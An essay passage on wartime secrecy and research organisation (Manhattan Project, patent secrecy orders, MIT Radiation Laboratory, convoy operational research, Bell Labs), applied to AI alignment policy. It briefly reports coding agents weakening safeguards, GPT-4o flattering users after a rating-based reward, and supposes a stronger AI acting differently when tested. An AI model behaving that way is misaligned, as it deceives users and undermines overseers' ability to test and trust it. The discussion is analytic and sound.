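Groves worried about published scraps of news because he thought every intelligence service pieced them together. Officials asked newspapers and radio stations to avoid certain words, such as "atomic energy," and added decoys such as "yttrium" to hide which words mattered. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* reprints a passage in which Groves recalls agreeing to this reluctantly, since the request itself showed editors that the government was interested. Silence could also give a secret away.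 In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

Compartmentalization also helped Groves manage people. He wrote that it made them "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to make a product rather than to satisfy their curiosity. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that histories of the bomb have emphasized the scientists' performance, whereas Groves saw their work as one of many critical components. He had to coordinate construction firms, chemical companies and several laboratories. Because compartmentalization kept everyone else from seeing the whole project, it also made it harder for them to second-guess him.

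In his 1975 lecture "Los Alamos from Below," the physicist Richard Feynman described the effects of compartmentalization at Oak Ridge. Workers there were separating uranium-235 without knowing its purpose. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw men moving large bottles of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A much smaller amount in solution could therefore start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

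Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with a message that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff learned how the danger arose. The officer in charge agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant. Feynman told the story thirty years later and enjoyed telling stories, so he may have embellished the details. But the mistake he describes is easy to make under Groves's rule, because the officers had been careful with the one number they had, and nobody had told them when it stopped applying.

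Feynman's other example comes from Los Alamos, where young soldiers ran the punched-card machines that did calculations for the bomb. They solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, working nights and inventing better procedures. Part of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at once, so telling them the purpose may not account for all of it.

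### The colloquium and the spies

Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer largely set compartmentalization aside. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, his experience at Berkeley had taught him the value of collaboration, and he rejected pressure to make scientists work in isolation. Cleared scientists from every discipline met at a weekly colloquium to discuss the whole problem of the bomb. Groves disliked this but was able to tolerate it because the laboratory stood on a remote mesa, censors read the mail, and scientists needed permission to travel. In effect, he kept secrets within the laboratory as a whole instead of dividing them among its workers. This openness probably helped in 1944, when Oppenheimer had to move much of his staff to implosion in a few weeks, since many of them already knew why the plutonium gun had failed.

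The colloquium also let spies learn more. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces listened to phone calls and read letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos. The public did not know there had been any until 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, confessed. Fuchs had worked on implosion and given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, had also passed on information about implosion.

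Compartmentalization limited the damage that David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also spied for the Soviet Union, could do. He knew only the parts he had helped to make and could offer little more than crude sketches. But Fuchs needed to understand implosion to do his job, so even a strict reading of Groves's rule would have let him learn much of what he gave away. Germany and Japan, the enemies Groves had most reason to fear, seem to have learned almost nothing of value.

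### What secrecy cost American inventors

American patents provide better evidence of the usual harms of secrecy than a single project can. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), by a co-author of the study of OSRD, examines a July 1940 law that let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret if publication might harm public safety or defense. The inventor got no patent while the order lasted, could not appeal, and soon risked up to two years in prison for telling anyone. Officials issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one in 25 wartime applications. For radar, the share reached 61 percent in the peak year.

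The procedure favored secrecy because any one of the four agencies reviewing applications could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Paul Stoutenburgh wrote to OSRD's director in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe." On November 30, 1945, the government canceled nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his study because the mass release did not cover them.

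Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these over one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Because this ruled out a direct comparison of secret and open patents, Gross used differences in how long secrecy lasted. An order on a 1940 application could last for years, while one on a 1945 application lasted only months. He compared secret patents with others of the same class and filing year, and tested whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy shortened. To check that the review itself was not causing the difference, he also used 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and left open.

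Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than reviewed but open ones to receive any later citation, while secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely. Gross takes this swing of roughly 13 points, which the open patents did not show, as evidence that long secrecy held back follow-on invention. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later, and the gap faded after that, so secrecy seems to have delayed the next generation of inventions rather than prevented it.

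Inventors also changed what they patented. Gross estimates that firms with prewar patents in a field were about 27 percentage points less likely to file there in the late 1940s if officials had made all of their wartime applications in that field secret, rather than almost none. The effect was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents, it reached 67 points just after the war. Products also appeared more slowly. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents were in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogs, compared with about a tenth of those from patents that officials had never reviewed.

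Organizations that held OSRD contracts seem to have escaped most of this. Gross found no detectable loss of citations for their secret patents and no clear shift in what they filed later. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted people, especially military suppliers, and they had the government as a customer. The data can't separate the effects of these two advantages. But the result fits what happened at Los Alamos, where secrecy did less harm because enough of the right people could talk to one another.

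The secrecy orders also worked. Gross identified 1,143 new word stems in the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in later patents and the Google Books collection. Stems from secret patents spread no differently from the others until 1945, when officials lifted the orders and use of those stems jumped.

Patents are an incomplete record of research. An inventor who files fewer patents may have stopped inventing or may be keeping trade secrets. Gross cannot be certain which, although the larger effect on small firms suggests real cuts in research. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation is evidence that two inventions are closely related, but weaker evidence that one inventor learned from the other. The citation record also begins only in 1947. Most importantly for alignment, patent counts can't be used to tell whether secrecy let a wrong result survive for lack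 of critics.

The wartime orders also took away patent rights, so part of their effect on firms came from lost profits. AI companies choose their own secrecy and expect to profit from it, so Gross's results about firms are a poor guide to how secrecy affects them. The delay in follow-on work is more likely to apply to AI companies, because outsiders can't build on a result they don't know about.

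### What AI companies withhold

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power. The company gave both competition and safety as reasons. In 2024 it hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users, with competitive advantage among its stated reasons. A model's written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about whether it is deceiving people, so hiding it deprived outside safety researchers of some of their data.

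Companies also fear theft, because anyone who stole a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the product without paying to train it. Staff can also take ideas to rivals, and companies have responded with something close to Groves's rule. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI employees working on o1, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Oak Ridge suggests that safety staff without access to a project could approve a precaution that made sense for the last AI model but not for the new one.

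The risk of misuse is a third reason to withhold, and it usually applies more to what an AI model can do than to how its makers built it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned a broad release but initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to reassure governments while persuading investors that their businesses were growing fast. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a company's caution serves each audience.

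AI companies publish a good deal about safety, including alignment methods, test results for new models, and some embarrassing failures, such as OpenAI's account of the coding agents that weakened its safeguards. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models and posted the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests. Neither company had to reveal its training methods, because testers need access only to the model.

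### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its work even though it had no product to protect. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that research would be "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

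One of Soares's reasons was that explaining MIRI's results to outsiders would take time and help few of them. MIRI was working on what he called deconfusion, the search for concepts clear enough that people can think about alignment without constantly talking nonsense. He compared its results so far to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

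Soares also feared that good ideas about alignment could speed up AI in general, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain the problem. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI could safely publish an idea like that. Probability theory can't recognize images by itself, but it was central to developing the systems that can. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find, Soares favored long delays before release.

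The policy was also meant to help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose risks they had not yet worked through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside. Soares hoped for the arrangement Oppenheimer had made, in which secrecy toward outsiders allowed openness inside. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get criticism from visiting researchers and show donors what they were paying for, but he still expected it to speed up the research considerably.

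In practice, MIRI's secrecy also applied inside the organization. A former researcher later wrote that managers told staff not to ask one another about their projects, and to go instead to an executive who could connect people doing similar work. Others defended such rules, arguing that armies and intelligence agencies assume any insider may let something slip. But those agencies usually know what they are protecting, while MIRI was still trying to formulate its problem. Chance conversations between colleagues are most likely to help at that stage.

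Two years after the announcement, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed." He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, and most of MIRI's other work remained unpublished. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had turned to informing policymakers and the public, after concluding that alignment research, including its own, had progressed far too slowly to prevent disaster.

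Secrecy may not have caused MIRI's failure, since most ambitious theoretical programs fail and many of them publish everything. Soares still saw some hope in the underlying theory. But the policy made the failure harder to learn from. Outsiders can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right, and a researcher who has the same idea may spend years finding out that MIRI already tried it. One employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, praised an earlier MIRI team for ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

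A separate group that worked with Soares until 2023 came to regret its caution about sharing his way of thinking, which it had feared might help AI companies build stronger systems. In the discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a member of the group estimated a roughly 15 percent chance that the way of thinking was useful at all, and a 15 to 50 percent chance that it would then spread, depending on how widely the group talked. Together these give a risk of roughly 2 to 8 percent. The earlier estimate of usefulness had been 45 percent, which made the risk look three times as large. According to the discussion, the group had lacked the evidence for that estimate and "should have shared more." Soares answered that he had never been confident his ideas would work, only that some of them might.

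### Telling the government first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. They began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

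Anthropic had handled a similar discovery differently in July, when it published improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked only on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them did the public no harm. Outsiders could also check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler speedup is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

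Outside cryptographers couldn't do that kind of checking in December. According to the joint statement, people come to trust cryptographic systems when repeated attempts to break them fail. Withholding the methods leaves most of the people who make those attempts with nothing to examine. The companies withheld them anyway because a published attack would have worked against systems that people still rely on. They could also protect the public without explaining the flaw, by urging everyone to move to newer post-quantum standards, which already existed and rest on different mathematics. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, after previously planning to take several years.

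Alignment researchers can rarely tell others how to fix a flaw while keeping its details secret. If a company discovered that its models could fool every available test, it could warn its rivals in general terms, but it would have no proven replacement tests to recommend. The rivals would need to know how the models had fooled the tests before they could start looking for a remedy.

### Separating safety from capabilities

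Many people would like AI companies to share safety findings even if they keep everything else secret. The case for this is strong because companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a failure in one company's model may well occur in another's. Sharing would also give outside groups such as Geodesic Research more to build on. CERN has a duty to publish its results, but unlike AI companies, it has no product for a rival to copy.

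Safety and capability advances often come from the same work, as they did with RLHF. A company that discovers a better version of RLHF has a commercial reason to call it a capability and keep it secret. Publishing can also do direct harm. A detailed account of how an agent evaded its monitors could help someone build an agent designed to do the same, and test questions published online may end up in the next model's training data.

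Soares's argument for delaying publication has weakened since 2018, partly by his own reasoning. He conceded that year that the risk of advancing AI mattered less if existing methods were already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence them. If OpenAI meets its 2028 target for an automated researcher, the long delays he proposed could outlast the period when the findings were most useful, and the follow-on work that Gross found missing would have come three or four years later.

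Some findings are much easier to share safely because they reveal little about how to build a stronger system, for example that a standard training method failed to remove a bad behavior or that a rival's model did poorly on a test. Abandoned approaches may be similarly safe to share. New training methods are harder, but a company could tell other companies' safety teams about them before it tells the public. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote down its rules for handling risky information partly so that organizations would not have to work out the terms of trust each time. As Conjecture admits, the penalty for a leak is mostly a ruined reputation, which matters in a small field but would probably matter less as the field grows.

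The default when nobody makes a decision also matters. During the war, a patent stayed secret until four agencies agreed to release it. Congress reversed this default in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which gave inventors a right to appeal and made each secrecy order expire after a year unless an agency renewed it. An AI company could set a similar expiry date on the secrecy of any safety finding it withholds, so that someone would have to argue each year for keeping it secret.

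## The MIT Radiation Laboratory and wartime operational research

Fission was a small part of OSRD's work. Gross and Sampat report that by the end of the war the agency had signed more than 2,500 research contracts and spent $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Radar was its largest program. Crews flew with early radar sets while scientists were still improving them, so the laboratory soon learned what was wrong with them. Researchers who study AI systems already in public use hope to learn about problems in much the same way.

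### Research by contract

When Vannevar Bush and three colleagues proposed a civilian research committee to Roosevelt in June 1940, the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. The new committee had eight members, no other staff and no precedent to follow. At its first meeting it split the work into five divisions by subject. It also decided to pay universities and firms to do the research instead of doing it itself, which was radical at the time. By the end of 1942 the weapons side of OSRD had 18 divisions, covering subjects from explosives to optics, each run by a scientist with a good deal of independence.

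Ideas for projects came from the divisions, the armed forces and Allied governments. A division drew up a plan listing a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on these plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. Contractors almost always started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The contract ran for perhaps six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. It specified a problem and a date for the final report but deliberately left the method to the researchers, which Bush called "giving a man his head."

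OSRD's emphasis on speed had drawbacks. It favored institutions that already had the people and equipment, so ten universities received more than 60 percent of its research money, and MIT alone received 23 percent. Several companies at first refused to sign contracts because the government would have decided who owned their inventions. OSRD then agreed to give most firms first claim to the patents, while the government kept a royalty-free license for military use. AI companies would probably demand similar terms before lending their best researchers to a public program.

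The UK's Alignment Project also pays outside researchers to work on problems that a public body cares about. But OSRD contracts worked because someone could state the problem in a sentence or two, and an officer could usually tell whether the final report had solved it. A funder of alignment research can leave the method open just as easily, but will find it harder to describe the problem.

### From magnetron to aircraft

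Radar sends out radio waves and detects the echoes from ships or aircraft. Several countries had working sets before the war, but most used long waves, which need large antennas. Microwaves, with a wavelength of around ten centimeters, would allow antennas small enough for aircraft and locate targets more precisely. OSRD's predecessor set up a microwave committee under Alfred Loomis, a rich American with a private laboratory, but the committee could not find a microwave source with enough power.

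In September 1940 a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard brought the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produced strong pulses at a wavelength of ten centimeters, to the United States. Loomis's committee and the British visitors planned a research program in three weeks and persuaded a reluctant MIT to host it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the organizers recruited most of the core staff at a nuclear physics conference on campus that fall. They named it the Radiation Laboratory to mislead outsiders into thinking it worked on nuclear physics, and so on nothing useful to the war.

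About 20 scientists began work on November 10, 1940, several months before MIT had a final contract. At its peak the laboratory employed nearly 4,000 people by Gross and Sampat's count, or 3,500 by Lincoln Laboratory's. It worked on more than 100 radar systems.

One of the most important radars was the one aircraft used to find U-boats on the surface. The magnetron was the missing component. By December 1940 the laboratory's staff had a primitive set with two dish antennas running on the roof of an MIT building. In February 1941 the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes, and the laboratory began regularly building small batches itself when the military needed them quickly.

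Manufacturing was harder than the scientists had expected. They had thought they could hand a working bench version to a company, which would make thousands. But few firms had any experience with microwaves, and those few were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications and test equipment, and some had to work out new ways of packing and shipping the parts.

The Radiation Laboratory and the factories began to exchange staff. A company sent engineers to MIT to learn how a radar set worked and prepare the drawings. Together they built and tested prototypes before the company set up a production line. Laboratory staff followed the set into the factory, and late in the war company engineers often worked on a project from start to finish. Scientists also went to bases and battlefronts, where they solved installation problems, trained operators and looked for new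 uses.

OSRD also sent scientists into the field because military testers working alone often misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from a trial. They might give up on a good set after one bad day, or rely on it for a job it could not do.

Lincoln Laboratory credits the airborne radar sets with turning the battle against the U-boats. U-boats sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942. They sank nine in September and October 1943 combined, while aircraft carrying the radar destroyed 25 U-boats. This comparison overstates radar's effect, because Germany had temporarily withdrawn its U-boats from the North Atlantic in May 1943 and never attacked as hard again. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) attributes the Allied victory to a slow accumulation of escorts, weapons, sensors, training and air cover. Radar was part of that, but its separate contribution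 is hard to measure.

Britain's early experience with radar also suggests that a better device is not always decisive. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), German and American prototypes were superior to almost all British radar sets in 1939. But Britain had a working air defense system because it had organized people to interpret radar reports and direct fighters toward the bombers within minutes, while Germany and the United States had a few sets and no effective organization to use them.

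### One step at a time, in one place

OSRD backed five ways of making bomb material at once, but it developed radar mostly in sequence, with designers using what they learned from each set to improve the next. Gross and Sampat think the difference reflects how much people already knew. Once the magnetron had arrived, radar work mainly involved applying and refining a technique. Fission researchers had no proven method to refine and too little time to try the options one after another.

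Parallel research efforts can also interfere with each other. OSRD encouraged companies to grow penicillin from mold while paying other researchers to synthesize it. Some firms allegedly hesitated to build fermentation plants because a synthetic drug might make the plants worthless. The chemists never produced a practical synthetic drug during the war, while monthly output from mold rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

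An alignment program modeled on radar would take a method that partly works, such as RLHF, and improve it with each new AI model. AI companies mostly do this already. Researchers who believe the field lacks a theory would consider this as misguided as perfecting one uranium process in 1941 and ignoring the other four. The radar model makes sense if today's methods are early versions of the right ones.

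The Radiation Laboratory grew so large that some people suggested dividing its microwave work among several universities. OSRD's weapons committee refused. Changing a radar set's transmitter affects its receiver, antenna and display, so the committee thought that splitting the work would make it less efficient and harder to coordinate and keep secret. The wartime historian Henry Guerlac, whom Gross and Sampat cite, added that some kinds of fundamental research could have been spread out more easily.

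The laboratory did give up one group, which worked on jamming enemy radar. Because that work had different aims, staff and security rules, OSRD moved the group to Harvard, where it grew to about 800 people. Alignment work might divide along similar lines. Researchers who change how a company trains its newest AI model need to sit near the people training it. Those who study small, public AI models or try to break a finished one can work elsewhere.

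The effects on industry lasted long after the laboratory closed at the end of 1945. *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (Gross and Roche, 2024) studies how the radar program helped to create an electronics industry. According to *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), which summarizes this research, the program left behind technical knowledge, experienced people, factories that could make the equipment, and a military that kept buying it. The paper also reports that regions with heavy OSRD research, including those around Boston and in what became Silicon Valley, produced more inventions and more new firms for decades. It tentatively attributes this to self-reinforcing local growth, because the effects do not seem to depend on how much government-funded invention a region had after the war.

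An alignment laboratory could train people who later work across industry, as the Radiation Laboratory did. But those people might also use their skills to make AI more capable, and no customer has yet promised to buy alignment the way the military bought radar.

### Copying wartime methods

Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project by comparing both with the Apollo program and two modern problems.

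| | OSRD | Manhattan and Apollo | Climate change | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific technical solution | No | Yes | No | No |
| Customers | Spread across the military | Concentrated | Widely spread | Widely spread |
| Coordination with other agencies and countries | Valuable | Not very valuable | Valuable | Valuable |
| Users must change how they work | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large private role in deployment | No | No | Yes | In some areas |
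| Existing equipment to replace | Little | Little | A great deal | Little |

Alignment would fall somewhere between OSRD and climate change. Private companies deploy the results, but the few that matter most replace their AI models every few months, so they don't have to scrap long-lived equipment such as power stations to adopt new methods.

COVID-19 research suffered from the lack of a coordinating agency. Outside Operation Warp Speed's work on vaccines, Gross and Sampat write, researchers crowded onto some questions and neglected others, and no one was responsible for sorting good evidence from bad. Alignment research has a similar gap, since public funders choose among the proposals they receive and each company chooses its own projects.

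Bush had mixed views about copying his agency. Shortly after the war he called it a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings." But in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his 1945 report to the president, he wrote that "we must proceed with caution" in applying wartime methods to peacetime. He had a political motive for urging caution, since he disliked officials directing science in peacetime and was arguing with people who wanted them to. Gross and Sampat warn that the history of OSRD relies heavily on the memoirs of the men who ran it.

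Their other cautions concern wartime conditions. With more than ten million Americans called up, nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform, and companies lent their best people at cost. Bush had the president's trust and, in effect, an unlimited budget. Research was also concentrated in a few dozen universities and a few hundred firms, whereas the United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of capable companies. That last difference matters less for AI, because a few firms have so much of the talent and computing power. The difference in motive matters more, because although many alignment researchers feel the urgency that OSRD's scientists felt, their employers are also competing for customers.

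James Conant, who ran OSRD's weapons research, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, because once the crisis came, scientists had to use what they already knew. Having that research done in advance may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Martin and Halina's objection that crash funding is risky while the principles are unknown therefore also applies to an agency like OSRD.

### Blackett and the convoys

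Some of the most useful wartime research involved no new equipment. Operational research was the scientific study of how equipment and tactics performed in use. In 1941 the physicist Patrick Blackett set up an operational research section at Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted U-boats. According to Lancaster University, his team included physicists, mathematicians, communications experts and biologists. That December he left to lead a similar directorate at the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy.

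*Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes an earlier attempt by Appleyard, a volunteer naval officer and peacetime electrical engineer, who analyzed convoy defense mathematically during the First World War. The Admiralty printed his analysis in early 1918 and ignored it. Blackett's groups had the advantage of working inside the commands they advised, where they could see the reports from each attack and talk to the officers who would have to act on their findings. Blackett later wrote that the groups found many of the vital problems themselves, before any officer had thought to ask.

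Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, with warships around the edge. The Admiralty wanted to know how large a convoy should be. Many people's instinct was to keep convoys small, so that a U-boat that found one would have fewer targets.

Suppose 80 merchant ships have to cross, and the navy has 16 escorts. It could send four convoys, each with 20 ships and four escorts. If the perimeter around 20 ships is 20 miles long, each escort has to guard five miles of it. If the navy instead sends all 80 ships together at the same spacing, they cover four times the area, but the perimeter only doubles, to 40 miles, so each of the 16 escorts guards two and a half miles.

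A convoy's perimeter grows with the square root of the number of ships, so with a fixed number of escorts per ship, the screen gets denser by the same factor. Combining four convoys into one therefore doubles the density. Lloyd and colleagues assume that a U-boat's chance of getting through is inversely proportional to the density, so that chance halves. A U-boat that gets inside can sink only a few ships, however many are there, so each attempt sinks half as many ships on average as before. U-boats will also make fewer attempts, because one convoy is harder to find than four.

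Blackett first found the pattern in the loss statistics, and another analyst later worked out the geometric reason for it, according to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. Blackett also tested the result by asking himself how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic.

American analysts checked the pattern on a larger set of voyages. The chapter *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) reports losses by convoy size for 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost 0.9 ships on average, and both those of 30 to 49 and those of 50 to 69 lost 1.0. At the middle of each size range, these losses come to about 4.5 percent of the ships in a small convoy, 2.5 percent in a medium one and 1.7 percent in a large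 one.

The geometry does not fully explain these figures, because the large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, between six and seven each, and so had thinner screens around their longer perimeters. Sternhell and Thorndike also attributed the figures to torpedo range. A typical torpedo could cross only three or four columns of ships before it ran out of range, so a U-boat firing into a huge convoy hit about as many ships as one firing into a moderately large convoy. They admitted that losses were too small for firm statistics, but their evidence on escorts was clearer. Each attacking U-boat sank an average of 0.88 ships against convoys with up to four escorts and 0.34 against those with ten or more.

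They also estimated how much convoys reduced shipping capacity. Ships in convoy waited for one another in port and sailed at the pace of the slowest. By their estimate, American coastal ships in convoy carried only 69 percent of what they could have carried sailing alone. At the assumed loss rates, ships sailing alone would have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months, and the convoys' total would have been higher only after that. A planner who expected a shorter war should therefore have let ships sail alone, despite the greater losses.

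### Setting the depth charge

Coastal Command's aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode at a chosen depth. Early in the war, crews set them for 100 or 150 feet, based on a calculation of how deep a U-boat could dive between spotting the aircraft and the explosion.

According to Lancaster University, Blackett's section thought the bombs were set to explode too deep. If a U-boat had time to dive to the set depth, the aircrew no longer knew where it was and would probably miss. If it had only begun to dive, the aircrew could see where it was, but the bomb exploded far beneath it.

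American analysts under the physicist Philip Morse found the same mistake. The navy's bombs exploded at 75 feet but could destroy a U-boat only within about 20 feet, so they could never kill one near the surface. HistoryNet reports that after the navy changed the setting to 25 feet, air attacks became five times as deadly, and the Germans concluded that the Americans had invented a stronger explosive. Crews may also have been improving in other ways, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out, but the distances make a large gain from the new setting easy to believe.

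No single crew could have discovered this, because most rarely attacked a U-boat and a miss could have many causes. The analysts had every crew's reports, so they could see the pattern.

### Learning from AI systems in use

AI companies also learn from use, sometimes just as quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the AI model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, praise bad ideas, and agree with users' doubts and anger. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days. The company later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

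Some of this would have been familiar at the Radiation Laboratory. The product went into service, people in the field found a fault that the laboratory had missed, and the engineers fixed it. The warnings before release are more troubling. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, but its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of those results.

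Front-line reports work best when users can recognize a failure and have a reason to mind. This was true of radar, because an airman with a faulty set failed to find U-boats and wanted it fixed. It is not always true of an AI system that gives advice, because a user may be delighted with a flattering answer, and the ratings that were supposed to reveal the flattery had helped to cause it.

Operational research suggests a partial remedy, which is to have analysts study many cases together instead of relying on each user's opinion. Companies can do this with their own records, but they rarely have one another's, so each may see a rare failure only once or twice and put it down to chance. A shared office could collect incident reports from several companies and analyze them together, much as Morse's group did for bomber crews.

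Even with complete records, such an office could study only AI systems that people are already using. The convoy research had a similar limit, and some of the analysts understood it. Large convoys were safer because U-boat commanders tried to slip inside and pick off ships one at a time. In September 1940 the Admiralty studied what would happen if U-boats stayed outside instead and fired long-range torpedoes into the mass of ships, a tactic called "browning." A torpedo fired this way is more likely to hit something when the convoy is dense. Lloyd and colleagues calculate that quadrupling a convoy's size would double the danger to each ship under browning, whereas it halved the danger under the Germans' actual tactics.

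To test this, they simulated an attack on convoy SC107, which lost 15 ships to 14 U-boats over several days in November 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats browning the same convoy sank 29 ships in a single attack. The result depends on assumptions, chiefly that the escorts would not have noticed the U-boats in time. But it means that the Admiralty's loss tables could all have been accurate and still have led it to choose the wrong convoy size if the Germans had changed tactics. The Germans had no comparable operational research and never tried such an attack.

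An AI system much more capable than today's might also behave in ways that don't appear in any record of current systems. For example, it might notice when people are testing it and act differently at other times. Good behavior in ten million conversations with a weaker system would be poor evidence that the stronger one wouldn't do this. The problem is worse than the Admiralty's in one respect, because a company may have to decide whether to release the stronger system before anyone outside has used it.

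The Admiralty responded by working out how the enemy could attack. Another of its papers was titled "How U-boats can greatly intensify their attack on shipping." Alignment researchers do something similar when they deliberately train an AI model to misbehave, as Hubinger and colleagues did. But the Admiralty's analysts knew roughly how far a German torpedo could run and how fast a U-boat could move, so they could calculate what a new tactic would achieve. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that does not exist yet.

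## Bell Labs

The Radiation Laboratory closed when the war ended. Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, also worked on radar, but it had opened in 1925 and had a permanent user, the telephone network. Its staff invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. Its scientists have won 11 Nobel Prizes, according to The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026). Mervin Kelly, who became the laboratory's executive vice president in 1944 and its president in 1951, described a much more deliberate arrangement than the one admirers often picture, in which brilliant people follow their curiosity at a company's expense.

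### Research, systems engineering and development

Mervin Kelly explained how Bell Labs worked to the Royal Society in London in 1950. John Pierce, who worked under Kelly for more than twenty years, quotes his ideas at length in *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975). Kelly did not schedule research, because nobody could predict when a new idea would work. He did not schedule "fundamental development," the first demonstrations of a really new device, either.

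Systems engineers compared this new knowledge with the needs of the telephone network. They decided which projects to start, what each should achieve and cost, and which technical approach to take. Development engineers then followed the plan on a strict program. They built a laboratory model, tested a preproduction version in the field, and finished a design that Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, could make.

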